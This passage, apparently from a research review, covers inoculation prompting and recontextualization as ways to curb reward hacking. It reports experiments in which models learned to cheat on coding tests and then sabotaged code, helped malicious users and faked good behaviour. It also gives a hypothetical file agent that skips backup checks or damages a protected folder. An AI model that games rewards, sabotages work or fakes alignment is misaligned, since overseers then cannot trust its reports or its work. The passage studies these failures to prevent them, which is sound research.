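Both groups had trained their models to imitate fixed examples. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own responses, so an instruction that permits cheating may also lead it to cheat more often during training. Recontextualization, a method that Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues published in the same month, avoids this by using two prompts. The model writes its responses to a prompt that discourages the bad behaviour, and training then treats them as responses to a prompt that permits it. The model therefore learns to associate any cheating that still earns a reward with permission to cheat. Tan and colleagues report that the method can reduce specification gaming, meaning the exploitation of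 flaws in a reward. They also cite a case study in which removing explanatory context from the training prompts increased reward hacking.

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) used coding tasks from the company's own training. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat and also began to sabotage code, cooperate with malicious users and fake good behaviour. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts corrected its behaviour in chats but not in tasks where it acted as an agent.

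When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The reward was equally flawed in both versions, so the instruction must have changed what the model learned from it. Because the researchers gave the model the knowledge of how to cheat, the study does not show how often ordinary training leads to sabotage.

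*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar split with two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Both exploited a loophole in the tests nearly every time when the training prompt included an added sentence, and almost never without it.

### Limits of training instructions

A model trained with inoculation can still cheat when asked to. Tan and colleagues found that some later instructions about writing code still led to misaligned answers. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation made two of the six models they examined more likely to misbehave on request. A file agent that has learned to skip the backup check when told that every folder has a backup will also skip it when a user wrongly says so.

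Small changes in wording can also matter. In the mathematics task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest testing instructions on the model before training and choosing the one that brings out the unwanted behaviour most strongly. In four settings, the correlation between how strongly an instruction did this and its later success ranged from 0.57 to 0.90. In a fifth, no instruction had any effect on the untrained model, so the test could not help choose between them. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that instructions often failed to bring out traits such as giving bad medical advice, perhaps because the model refused harmful requests. Longer training may also weaken the protection.

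Wichers and colleagues note that the developer must know the unwanted behaviour in advance to describe it, which is the main limit for unforeseen situations. A general description can help, since the instruction about a malicious assistant worked on three different kinds of data. A developer might tell a file agent that the exercise rewards only free disk space, which could cover kinds of damage she has not thought of. But this would only keep the agent from learning that such damage is acceptable elsewhere. The agent would still have to learn about the court order to leave a protected folder alone.

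*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a related approach, labelling each training example with the kind of evaluation it received. The model is meant to learn how its behaviour should change with the quality of the evaluation, so that a developer can later ask for the behaviour a stronger evaluation would reward. The only evidence for this approach so far is two small proof-of-concept experiments.
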